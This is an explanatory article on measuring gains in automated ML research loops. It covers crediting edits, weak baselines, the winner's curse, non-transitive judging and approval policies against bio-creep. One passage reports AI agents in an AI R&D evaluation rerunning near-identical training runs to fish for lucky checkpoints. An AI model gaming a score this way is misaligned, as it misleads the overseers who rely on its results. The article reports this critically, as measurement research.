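| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
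| 5 | 7 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 12 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 22 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements with autoresearch. Testing every combination of those improvements once would take one GPU about ten years at twelve runs an hour.

One run of each recipe wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The interaction between A and B combines four scores, so its standard error is 0.5 × √4 = 1 point, which is too large to distinguish an interaction of −0.8 from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 takes 25 runs of each of the four recipes, or 100 runs for one pair of changes.

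Engineers can save runs by grouping changes. Sorting twenty edits into data, architecture, optimizer and schedule groups leaves only 16 combinations to test. Engineers can also estimate Shapley values from a sample of the orders in which edits could be added. Ten random orders of twenty edits require testing at most 192 recipes. Some combinations can't exist in a loop that edits code. If edit 12 rewrites a function that edit 7 introduced, no recipe can contain edit 12 without edit 7, so engineers have to credit the two as a group.

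Ignoring interactions between changes can give badly wrong totals. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute various training changes save in small language models. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that the modern recipe would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured saving was 7.9 times.

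Gundlach and colleagues then scaled down the separate gains in proportion to match the combined gain, using a logarithmic scale because these gains multiply. For A and B, whose gains add, the same approach would give 1.47 and 0.73. It requires testing only the reference, the final recipe and each change alone, but it fails when one change helps only after another has been made. In the earlier example, where C loses half a point without A, it would give A 4 points and C −2.

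### When the reference is too easy to beat

A frozen reference holds every candidate to the same standard, but if that standard is low, almost any change looks good. Suppose the reference scores 50, and tuning its learning rate would raise it to 53. Ten changes that partly make up for the bad learning rate might each score 52. All ten reports of a 2-point gain would be accurate, but the ten changes together might add only 3 points, and none of them alone would beat the reference with a tuned learning rate.

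*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) surveyed research on ad hoc retrieval, the search-engine task of ranking documents for a new query. It collected results on standard test collections published at two leading conferences, one from 1998 to 2008 and the other from 2004 to 2008. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, but the survey found no evidence that retrieval technology had improved over the decade.

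Many of the reported gains were statistically significant, as Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues noted in *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper. But a significant gain over a baseline doesn't show that the baseline was any good. Lin (2018) found that researchers in the field were still comparing their results with cherry-picked baselines. In language processing, by contrast, authors usually copied the best earlier results into each new paper, which made a lack of progress easier to notice.

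A more recent case concerns optimizers, the rules that turn each training error into a change of weights. AdamW has long been the standard, and most papers on newer optimizers claimed that these trained language models twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping the new value if the loss fell by more than 0.003, until no change helped. They defined speedup as the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount needed by the other optimizer.

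| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured, up to about 0.5 billion parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | none of significance | – |
| MARS | 2× | below 1.2× on average | – |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | below 1.2× on average | – |
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |

The highest speedup in their tests was 1.4×. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers. The claim for Soap held up best, and its developers had tuned their baseline separately.

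Optimizers can need different settings, so giving two of them the same ones doesn't make a comparison fair. The best weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. A fault elsewhere in the training setup can also weaken a tuned baseline. The developers of Sophia, another optimizer, had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower.

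At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speedup no longer improved results on other tests. AdamW averaged 67.15% over ten benchmarks and Muon 66.98%. The experiments stop at that size, and tuning one setting at a time can miss pairs of settings that work only together. They could therefore have missed a small advantage for some optimizer, though they are much less likely to have missed a doubling of speed.

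A reference can also become too easy to beat as training budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of language models with the same modern design, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2× against ordinary transformers, the design used in nearly all current language models. The recipe never changes, and the apparent growth arises because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale, from 7.9× at one level of loss to 29× at a lower one. The 63% figure is rough because it is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, but the contrast holds for any reference whose disadvantage grows with compute.

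### Why the gains add up to more than the total

Companies that test changes on their websites have a similar problem with totals. In an online experiment, a company shows a change to a random group of users, compares them with everyone else, and launches the change if it does well. At the end of the year, it may add up the measured gains from the changes it launched. Lee and Shen (2018) studied the bias in such totals in *Winner's Curse*. As *MUSE* (2025) describes their work, the winner's curse inflates any total that counts only the significant results.

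If the noise is normally distributed, the expected excess in the sum is

Σ σᵢ × φ((*c*ᵢ − θᵢ)/σᵢ),

where θᵢ is the true effect of change *i*, σᵢ is the standard error of its measurement, *c*ᵢ is the result it needs for launch, and φ is now the height of the standard normal curve. The sum covers all the experiments, including those that didn't lead to a launch. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that each truly add 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.5, and launches those that measure at least 1. Five or six will pass. On average their measured gains will add up to 6.6 points, although their true gains add up to only 1.1. Running more experiments doesn't solve the problem, because each one adds to the excess, and *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that the bias in such totals can be severe.

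The formula contains the true effects, which nobody knows, so Lee and Shen substitute estimates and subtract the resulting bias from the total. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) correct each experiment separately. They shrink its measured effect towards zero, shrinking large effects proportionally less. They compared 167 experiments at Meta with later repeats on new samples. On average, the corrected estimates were 21% closer to the repeat results than the raw estimates were.

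A company can also measure the total effect directly by keeping a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version while everyone else gets the winning changes. GrowthBook's *Holdout Experiments*, a guide from a maker of testing software, explains that this measures the combined effect of all the changes, including their interactions. Datadog, which also sells such software, notes that a larger holdout gives a more reliable total but leaves fewer users for new experiments.

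Eppo, another vendor, argues that in online experiments interactions rarely explain a large gap between the sum of the individual gains and the total gain. It cites evidence from Microsoft that unexpected interactions are rare and tiny. The gap between 21.7 and 7.9 suggests that interactions matter more in training recipes, where nearly all changes affect the same weights, than on websites, where two changes often affect different pages.

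A training loop can get the benefits of a holdout without withholding anything from users. An engineer keeps the frozen reference and retrains it alongside the final recipe, with fresh seeds and on the same machines. With 16 runs of each and run-to-run noise of 0.5 points, the standard error of the total gain is about 0.18. If the logged gains add up to more than this total, the explanation depends on how the loop measured each edit. When it measures each edit on top of the incumbent, the true gains sum exactly to the total, even if the edits interact. Any large excess in the logged sum then comes from lucky measurements, provided the loop rescored the incumbent every time under unchanged conditions. When it measures each edit alone against the frozen reference, luck and interactions both contribute to the gap.

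### How teams keep track

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company developed SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. It advises starting from a proven recipe, as the developers of Kimi K2 did with DeepSeek-V3, and never changing anything without testing that it helps. A change passes if it improves the abilities the team cares about, or brings another benefit, such as lower memory use, without reducing performance too much. The team then adds it to the recipe, and the result becomes the baseline for the next test. For teams with enough compute, the playbook suggests testing each change individually and then removing each in turn from the full recipe.

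The playbook's compute figures show why most teams stop there. A standard test trained a 1-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs for a day and a half, or 288 GPU-hours. Removing each of ten changes in turn would take 2,880 GPU-hours, about 1% of the 276,480 used for SmolLM3's main training run. A full factorial design would take about 295,000, more than the main run.

Hugging Face also warns that a change can produce a gain just by adding parameters. Its engineers count the parameters and adjust the width or number of layers to keep model sizes roughly equal. The company also says that, in its experience, a change that hurts a small model can be safely ruled out for a large one. This advice is more doubtful, because Gundlach and colleagues think some changes might hurt at small scale and help at large scale, though they don't identify one. Either way, a gain credited to a change in a small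 model is established only at that scale until someone repeats the test on a larger one.

In loops run by agents, the software can keep the records. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, an agent submits each trial with a one-sentence hypothesis, the gain it expects and the version it started from. The software adds the code changes, the score, the timing and one of nine outcome labels, such as "keep", "discard", "crash" or "size blocked". Of the 1,197 trials in the three main searches, 45 improved the score, 592 ran properly without improving it, and 560 failed.

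Records of failures helped later agents. In the search for a model that fits in 16 megabytes, trial 587 had a good score but was 2,056 bytes too large. An agent freed enough space, and trial 596 became the new best. Ning and colleagues, who ran the project, also tested agents that could see only the best score from earlier trials. Those agents produced 3 improvements in 200 trials, compared with 16 for agents that had the records. They ran each version only once, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the agents without records also exceeded the evaluation time limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% for agents with them.

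In the nanochat search, the order in which changes were adopted affects how much credit each one gets. The CORE score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244, and more than half of this gain, 0.0334, came in trial 20, which trained on more data. An agent had freed the time for that data in trial 7 by switching the model to a faster way of computing attention. If each change is credited with the gain recorded when it was adopted, trial 20 gets most of the credit. But removing trial 7's change from the final recipe would probably push the run past its time limit and leave it without a valid score, so a removal test would credit trial 7 with the whole gain. The final recipe also trained on about eleven times as much data for its size as the original, within the same time limit, so a reference recipe that used its time more fully would probably have left less to gain.

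Some improvements are too small to attribute to any particular change. On the 16-megabyte task, 36 improvements lowered the loss by a total of 0.0088, an average of about 0.00024 each. Trial 746 lowered it by 0.000005. The software shows an agent a notice that its line of work may be exhausted when each of its last five trials has changed the score by less than 0.0005.

### A minimum record

A log like this shows what each edit added at the time, but the other measures need further runs. A team can do those runs after the search if it has kept:

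- a working copy of the frozen reference, with its data and software versions
- the parent of each version and the exact difference between them, with one change per edit where possible
- the reason for each edit and the expected gain, written before the run
- the score, seed, hardware and duration of every run, including repeats and new scores for the incumbent
- the cause of each failure
- the amount of tuning that the reference and the candidates each received
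- anything that training carried over a restart, such as the optimizer's state or the position in the data.

Teams easily forget which state training carries across a restart. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a team that changes both the optimizer and the order of the training data, then reports a single gain. It recommends changing one source of carried-over state while holding the others fixed, and declaring the attribution tests and seeds in advance. Without that declaration, a team could try several data orders and publish the one that favours its preferred change.

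Afterwards, the useful test that needs the fewest runs compares the reference, the final recipe, and the final recipe with each edit removed in turn. For twenty edits and four seeds each, that makes 88 runs, or a little over seven hours of autoresearch on one GPU. If several edits appear to contribute nothing, the engineer should also score the recipe without all of them before deleting them, because some may duplicate one another.

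## Keeping scores comparable across rounds

Between round 3 and round 30, the test questions, grader, compute budget, hardware and reference may change along with the model. An engineer who compares scores from the two rounds usually assumes that only the model has changed, and so can mistake any of these other changes for progress.

| Change | Example of false progress |
|---|---|
| Test questions | A model solves 80 of 100 easy questions and 40 of 100 hard ones, for a score of 60%. The team drops 40 of the hard questions, of which the model had solved 16, and the score rises to 65%. |
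| Grader | A new grader accepts one in ten of the answers that the old one rejected. A score of 60% becomes 64%. |
| Compute budget | The team doubles the training time per candidate, and the same recipe reaches a lower loss. |
| Hardware | A faster GPU fits more training steps into the same five minutes, so even an unmodified autoresearch script reaches a lower loss, as Red Hat found. |
| Reference | A recipe scores 70 in both rounds. The team compares it with a reference that scores 60 in round 3 and with another that scores 57 in round 30, so its gain grows from 10 points to 13. |

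Scores from everyday work are especially hard to compare because the tasks keep changing. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 report on how it uses its own models, puts the success rate of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The tasks come from real sessions, and a Claude model judges whether each one succeeded. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can shift the rate in the short term. Such changes could easily explain a rise of three or four points, though probably not one of 50.

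A team that expects to change its grader should save every model's answers, so that the new grader can score the old answers too. Regrading takes far less compute than running the old models again, and some of those models may no longer run.

The compute budget includes the tokens agents use to think as well as training time. Zou and colleagues ran every FML-bench job on the same type of GPU and limited the number of steps, but did not limit how long agents could think between steps. This suits a comparison of search strategies. In a loop that runs for months, though, later agents might use ten times as many tokens per step, which is a larger budget even if the number of steps stays the same.

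Changing the number of candidates per round also makes scores less comparable, because of the winner's curse. With noise of 0.5 points, going from four equally good candidates to 20 raises the winning score by 0.42 points on average, even though the candidates are no better.

### Two ways to normalise a gain

Tasks have different scales, so a team that wants one number for several tasks has to normalise the gains first. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, use the share of the gap to a perfect score that a candidate closes:

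(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The baseline is the model's score before the agents train it. The FML-bench score instead divides the improvement by the metric's whole range and counts any loss as zero. The table applies both measures to accuracy, which runs from 0% to 100%.

| Case | Reference | Candidate | Share of gap closed | Improvement divided by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the scale | 60% | 70% | 10/40 = 0.25 | 0.10 |
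| Near the ceiling | 95% | 97% | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Poor reference | 20% | 70% | 50/80 = 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Loss | 60% | 55% | −5/40 = −0.13 | 0 |

On a single task with a frozen reference, each measure divides the raw gain by a constant, so both rank improvements the same way. They can disagree when a team averages results across several tasks. Suppose candidate X raises one task from 95% to 97% and leaves another at 60%, while candidate Y leaves the first at 95% and raises the second from 60% to 70%. X has the higher average share of the gap closed (0.20 versus 0.125), but Y has the higher average improvement divided by range (0.05 versus 0.01).

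It makes sense to give more credit near the ceiling, because the remaining errors are often the hardest to fix. But measuring gains as a share of the remaining gap also magnifies noise there. A point gained by luck adds 0.2 to the share when the reference scores 95%, but only 0.025 when it scores 60%. Anthropic also notes that benchmarks often contain unsolvable questions and wrong answers, so the true ceiling may be below 100%. If the best achievable score is 98%, a candidate that goes from 95% to 97% has closed two thirds of the gap, rather than the 40% calculated from a ceiling of 100%.

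Neither measure corrects for a weak reference. When the reference falls from 60% to 20%, the same model at 70% scores 2.5 times as high by the share of the gap and five times as high by the range. The weak-baseline inflation found in optimizer research would therefore remain under either kind of normalisation.

How a measure treats losses matters most in a long loop. If a candidate starts from 60% on two tasks, then gains 10 points on one and loses 30 on the other, it averages 0.05 by the range measure, which counts the loss as zero. Its average share of the gap, which includes the loss, is −0.25.

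Chen and colleagues combine three to five safety benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of the shares, and the result is zero if any benchmark is at or below its baseline. This keeps an agent from neglecting one benchmark to improve the others, but it makes the total very sensitive to noise when a share is near zero. If a method closes half the gap on three benchmarks and has no effect on a fourth, a measured share of 0.01 on the fourth gives a total of 0.19, while −0.01 gives zero.

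Measures of error with no upper limit need another approach. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) converts an error *m* to 1/(1 + *m*), so that no error scores 1 and very large errors score close to 0. The score depends on the units. Halving an error of 1 metre raises the score by 0.167 if *m* is in metres, but by only 0.010 if it is in centimetres.

Some benchmarks set their scale by results that other agents or people have achieved. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes the scoring of AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks. The worst result by any agent counts as 0 and the best published result as 1, with a logarithmic scale between them. If those two results are 20% and 90% accuracy, each halving of the error rate adds one third to the score, so a model with 60% accuracy gets 0.33. But if a new agent got 0% accuracy and the benchmark updated its scale,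 the same model's score would rise to 0.40.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) divides an agent's score by the score of a human solution that the agent can't see. If the human solution scores 80% and the supplied baseline scores 60%, an agent gets 0.75 for returning the baseline unchanged. Subtracting the baseline's score from both scores before dividing would give that agent zero.

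### Two fixed yardsticks for AI research

Anthropic repeats one test whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

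In a footnote, Anthropic says that these multiples depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should read them as speedups of real training. Suppose half the original running time came from an obvious mistake that every model fixes. Correcting it in the starting code would halve the two results to 1.5 and 26 times, but Mythos Preview's code would still be about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than either multiple. The comparison with people is less precise, because a researcher given more than eight hours would presumably exceed 4 times.

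If results were scored by the share of running time removed, Opus 4 would get 67% and Mythos Preview 98%. Those scores would suggest that little room for improvement is left and would hide the 17-fold difference in speedup, so a ratio suits this task better than the share of a gap.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the first results of InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents start from a strong baseline and have to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compares their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-authored method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

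On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the valid part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch could exclude these gains only because it checked the work as well as the final score.

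The results are weak evidence about research in general because they cover only a few models and compare them with a single method. SDPO is also a demanding standard, since published methods are usually the successes among many attempts. Even so, the 15% figure is more useful than a gain over the baseline alone, because it shows how much more a good human idea achieved on the same problem.

The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, though it still fell short of the original. Its score isn't comparable with Sol's, even though the task and scoring stayed the same, because it measures how well Astra could recall and implement a known method.

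### Beating the last winner but not the original

If every model gets a numerical score on the same test, and C scores higher than B and B higher than A, then C must also score higher than A. Models can still get worse over successive rounds if the loop accepts a small loss each time, which is called bio-creep, or if it selects models that scored well by luck. But contests between two models can produce a cycle in which C beats B, B beats A, and A beats C, even without noise or accepted losses. Statisticians call such results non-transitive.

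Suppose a judge prefers whichever of two models is better on at least two of three qualities.

| Model | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| First winner | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second winner | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The first winner beats the original model on clarity and brevity, and the second winner beats the first on accuracy and clarity. But the original beats the second winner on accuracy and brevity, so after two rounds of improvement, the loop has produced a model that loses to the one it started with.

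Biologists have seen this happen in yeast. In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) let yeast evolve for 1,000 generations and froze samples along the way. In one population, yeast from generation 335 was 3.8% fitter than the original, and yeast from generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter than yeast from generation 335. Yet the generation 1,000 yeast often lost in direct competition with the original, although the two gains would add up to an advantage of about 5%.

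The cause was a virus inside the yeast cells that makes a toxin and also protects its host against it.

1. The original yeast made the toxin and was immune to it.
2. By generation 335 the virus no longer made the toxin, because all the yeast's competitors were immune and the toxin gave no advantage.
3. By generation 1,000 the yeast had lost its immunity too, since no competitor made the toxin any more.
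4. When Buskirk and colleagues put the latest yeast back with the original, the toxin killed it.

Removing the virus from the original yeast confirmed this. The latest yeast then won by 4.3%, whatever the proportions at the start. When the original still carried the virus, the latest yeast could win only if it started in large enough numbers.

The most widely cited case of yeast losing to its ancestor is a 1983 experiment by Paquin and Adams. Buskirk and colleagues doubt that it compared yeast with its true descendants. Paquin and Adams reported four successive takeovers by fitter yeast in 245 generations, but even the most beneficial mutation known in those conditions would need at least 150 generations to take over once. The experiment probably compared lineages that coexisted.

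That leaves one well-documented line of descent, though the conditions for it were common. About half of the 142 populations lost some or all of their ability to kill, and about 10% lost both that ability and their immunity. In *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the experiment, Greig and Ono (2021) argue that the effect probably doesn't depend on a virus, since many species have rock-paper-scissors relationships. A training loop could lose an ability in a similar way if a candidate only has to beat the incumbent and competing against the incumbent never tests that ability.

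### Lenski's frozen ancestors

The biologist Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, which began in 1988, shows how a frozen reference can work for decades. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, describe 12 populations that grow by about 6.6 generations a day. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, and the bacteria revive when thawed. Researchers can therefore put any generation in a flask with the ancestor and see which grows more. They calculate relative fitness as

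*w* = ln(*A*_final/*A*_initial) / ln(*B*_final/*B*_initial),

where *A* and *B* are the numbers of evolved and ancestral bacteria. If the evolved bacteria multiply 200-fold while the ancestor multiplies 20-fold, *w* is 5.30/3.00, or 1.77.

These comparisons are mostly transitive over long periods. De Visser and Lenski ran hundreds of competitions with 21 samples from one population and found no significant departure from transitivity. But when Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues tested strains with one or two early mutations from the same experiment (*Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, 2025), they found that in about 80% of pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was at the start. In several groups of three, results against one strain mispredicted the contest between the other two, typically by around 20% per growth cycle in either direction. One reason is that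 a fast-growing majority uses up the sugar sooner, which leaves less time for differences in growth to add up.

Winning a contest also doesn't show that the winner does better alone. *The stagnation paradox* points out that Lenski's evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows in its own flask. Conversely, *Cryptic Fitness Advantage*, a paper on competing kinds of yeast, notes that where fitness is non-transitive, results against an ancestor don't show which of two current rivals would win. A loop that promotes candidates by contest therefore needs to compare them with both the incumbent and the frozen reference.

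### Language models as judges

Many teams compare language models by having another model judge which of two answers is better, and they often rank models by their win rate against one fixed baseline model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these judgments are consistent, using 20 models on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 4% to 8% of instructions produced inconsistent preferences among three models, compared with 21% to 23% for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

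These inconsistencies affected the ranking even though no three models formed a circle overall. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each model *i* a strength γᵢ and predicts that

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(γ_B − γ_A)).

So the odds multiply along a chain. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. GPT-4 Turbo therefore ranks above GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, although the two tie when compared directly.

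When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. This is less serious than it sounds, because a single swap between two closely matched models makes both count as inconsistent. But successive winners in a training loop are usually closely matched too, and preferences were least consistent when models were similar.

Much of the problem comes from position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), on long answers to questions, tests newer judges and reports circular preferences in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) shows the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counts only the groups of three models in which no verdict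 changes with the order. At most 1.7% of those groups are circular.

Low averages can hide problems with particular inputs. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar found that judgments of summaries had average transitivity violation rates of only 0.8% to 4.1%, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one circle, in which the judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Xu and colleagues recommend showing each pair of answers in both orders, having every model play every other in a round-robin tournament, and summarising the results as Bradley–Terry strengths. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4%. A full tournament takes many comparisons, so they also propose choosing opponents of similar strength as results come in. Placing a new model on a leaderboard of 32 then takes five matches instead of 31.

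A tournament score depends on which models take part. Zou and colleagues report that the AI Scientist v2 won 58.5% of its pairings with other agents and autoresearch won 57.4%. Adding several weak agents would raise both figures even if neither agent improved, so a loop that reports win rates needs to keep some of the same opponents from round to round.

### Replacing a worn-out reference

In a contest, a frozen reference can stop giving useful comparisons because it loses too often. If a judge makes 400 comparisons and a candidate wins 98% of them, it has only eight losses, and a few chance verdicts could change its estimated strength considerably. Measuring its strength as precisely as that of a candidate that wins half its comparisons would take about 13 times as many comparisons. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* (Wiser and Lenski, 2015) found the same problem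 with bacteria. As the evolved populations improved, the ancestor became rare in the shared flasks and the measurements became noisier.

A reference also stops being useful if models learn its contents in training, as happened with SDPO, or if nobody can run it any more. Changes in the candidates can end a comparison too. Lenski and colleagues had to leave out three of their 12 populations because two no longer formed colonies that they could count reliably and another had evolved to eat a different nutrient.

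Replacing a reference while keeping scores comparable requires a bridge run, which scores the old and new references under the same conditions. Wiser and Lenski tried a strain from generation 5,000 as the reference in place of the ancestor. In each of ten repeats, they also ran the ancestor against the new reference and used the result to convert the other scores to the old scale. The two references gave almost identical fitness curves over 50,000 generations. The new one was no more precise, even though the evolved bacteria had reached a relative fitness of about 1.8, so replacing the ancestor early would have gained nothing.

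Lenski and colleagues later used a strain from generation 40,000 to measure small gains in the generations after it. They checked it against predictions from the older data and found a correlation of 0.82 across nine populations, with no consistent error. Because this strain was more closely matched to the later generations, they could run each competition for three days instead of one, and they detected an average gain of 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000.

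Suppose a team running a training loop makes the incumbent from round 20 its new reference and switches to a harder test at the same time. The team retrains the old and new references 16 times each and scores them on both tests.

| Recipe | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 52 | 41 |
| New reference, from round 20 | 64 | 53 |
| Incumbent in round 30 | – | 58 |

The incumbent in round 30 is 5 points better than the new reference, which was 12 points better than the original, for a total gain of 17 points. Without the bridge run, the score would seem to have fallen from 64 to 58 between rounds 20 and 30.

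The addition works because both references lost 11 points on the new test. If the original had scored 45, the gap between them would have shrunk from 12 points to 8, and a point on the new test wouldn't be equivalent to a point on the old one. In that case, the team should start a new series and report a gain of 13 points on the new test. The team could also score one or two older incumbents to check whether the conversion holds between the two references.

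For pairwise contests, the odds multiply instead. If the new reference beats the original 90% of the time and a candidate beats the new reference 60% of the time, the candidate's odds against the original are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, so it should win about 93% of the time. The team can check this by testing the candidate directly against the original. If the candidate wins only 80% of the time, the team can't rely on the multiplied odds.

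Every bridge adds error. With noise of 0.5 points between runs and 16 runs per average, the standard error rises from 0.18 points for a direct comparison with the original to 0.25 after one replacement and about 0.40 after four. A team should therefore keep the original reference working after replacing it, and occasionally compare the incumbent with it directly.

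## Detecting small losses that build up over many rounds

Promotion rules often accept a candidate that scores slightly below the version it replaces, because the change has another benefit, such as a faster model, or because a small measured loss may be noise. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss at which a rule still counts a candidate as no worse. Suppose the margin is 0.5 points and each round loses 0.3. If the loop compares each candidate with the previous version, every candidate passes, and after twenty rounds the model is 6 points worse. Comparing with the frozen reference would stop the decline in round two, when the total loss reaches 0.6 and exceeds the margin.

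The frozen reference gives too little protection once the loop has made progress. If the incumbent is 5 points above the reference, a candidate only 1 point above the reference still passes, and promoting that candidate loses 4 points at once.

Candidates can pass both comparisons every round while performance slowly declines. An incumbent that starts 5 points above the reference could lose 0.3 points a round for 18 rounds before it fell more than 0.5 points below the reference. The loop also has to compare each candidate with the best version it has approved so far. That would stop the decline in the second round, when the total loss reached 0.6 points.

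A large total loss is also much easier to measure than a small one. Suppose a model has about 80% accuracy, and a test should catch a real loss four times out of five with a 5% false alarm rate. The test needs roughly 220,000 questions per model to detect a loss of 0.3 percentage points, but only 550 to detect a loss of 6 points. Giving both models the same questions lowers both numbers.

### Approval policies for medical software

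The term bio-creep comes from drug trials that compare each new drug with the last one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in diagnostic software. Before 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed each update separately. That year it proposed letting manufacturers update their software under a procedure agreed in advance, but it didn't specify how to decide which updates to approve.

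Feng and colleagues judge a diagnostic model by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update from model *f* to model *f*′ is acceptable if

*m*ₖ(*f*′) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − εₖ for every measure *k*, and *m*ₖ(*f*′) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one,

where *m*ₖ is the score on measure *k* and εₖ is its margin. So the new model has to be better on one measure and no more than the margin worse on the other. With margins of 5 points, a model with 80% on both measures can go to 77.5% sensitivity and 81.25% specificity. A second update can then make the opposite trade. Both updates are acceptable, but the model ends at 78.75% on each measure, worse than the original in every respect.

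They simulated six policies:

- Blind approves every update.
- Fixed keeps the first model permanently.
- Baseline approves an update that is acceptable compared with the first model.
- Reset approves an update that is acceptable compared with the latest approved model. Despite its name, this policy moves the comparison point forward and has nothing to do with resetting a loop's starting point.
- BAC (bad approval count) requires an update to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far.
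- BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) has the same requirement, but allows more approvals when the software is clearly improving.

A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved model. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. It tests a candidate against the approved models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, every test can use the candidate's full error allowance, so comparing it with more models doesn't make each test stricter. Candidates draw their allowances from a shared budget, and each allowance returns to the budget when its tests leave the window. With an endless window, the budget would run out and approvals would stop.

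BABR adds to the budget each time a model proves better than the last benchmark on at least one measure and no worse on the other. It limits the number of bad approvals divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks.

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with margins of 5 points. A candidate that didn't pass immediately could wait a few steps while new patient data came in.

Over 200 steps, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures alternating. Reset fell from about 79% on both to 71.5% sensitivity and 71.9% specificity, a larger loss than its own margin. Baseline, BAC and BABR stayed within about a point of the first model.

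In the rise-and-fall scenario, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then switched between declining and improving every ten steps, for 100 steps in all. Baseline approved nearly every proposal that was better than the weak first model, including those made during the declines, and ended at 74.9% on both measures. Reset ended at 80.1% and had the highest average performance of any policy, with BAC and BABR close behind.

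The developer retrained the same simple model 40 times on a growing data set. All the policies except Fixed ended within a point of each other, but Blind reached that level fastest because nearly every update was good.

**Large gains.** Each of 20 proposals improved both measures by 4 points over the latest approved model. Blind was again fastest, followed by Baseline and Reset. BAC and BABR were slower but reached the same final level.

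The table gives average sensitivity over each run, with the expected number of bad approvals in the worst 15-step window in brackets.

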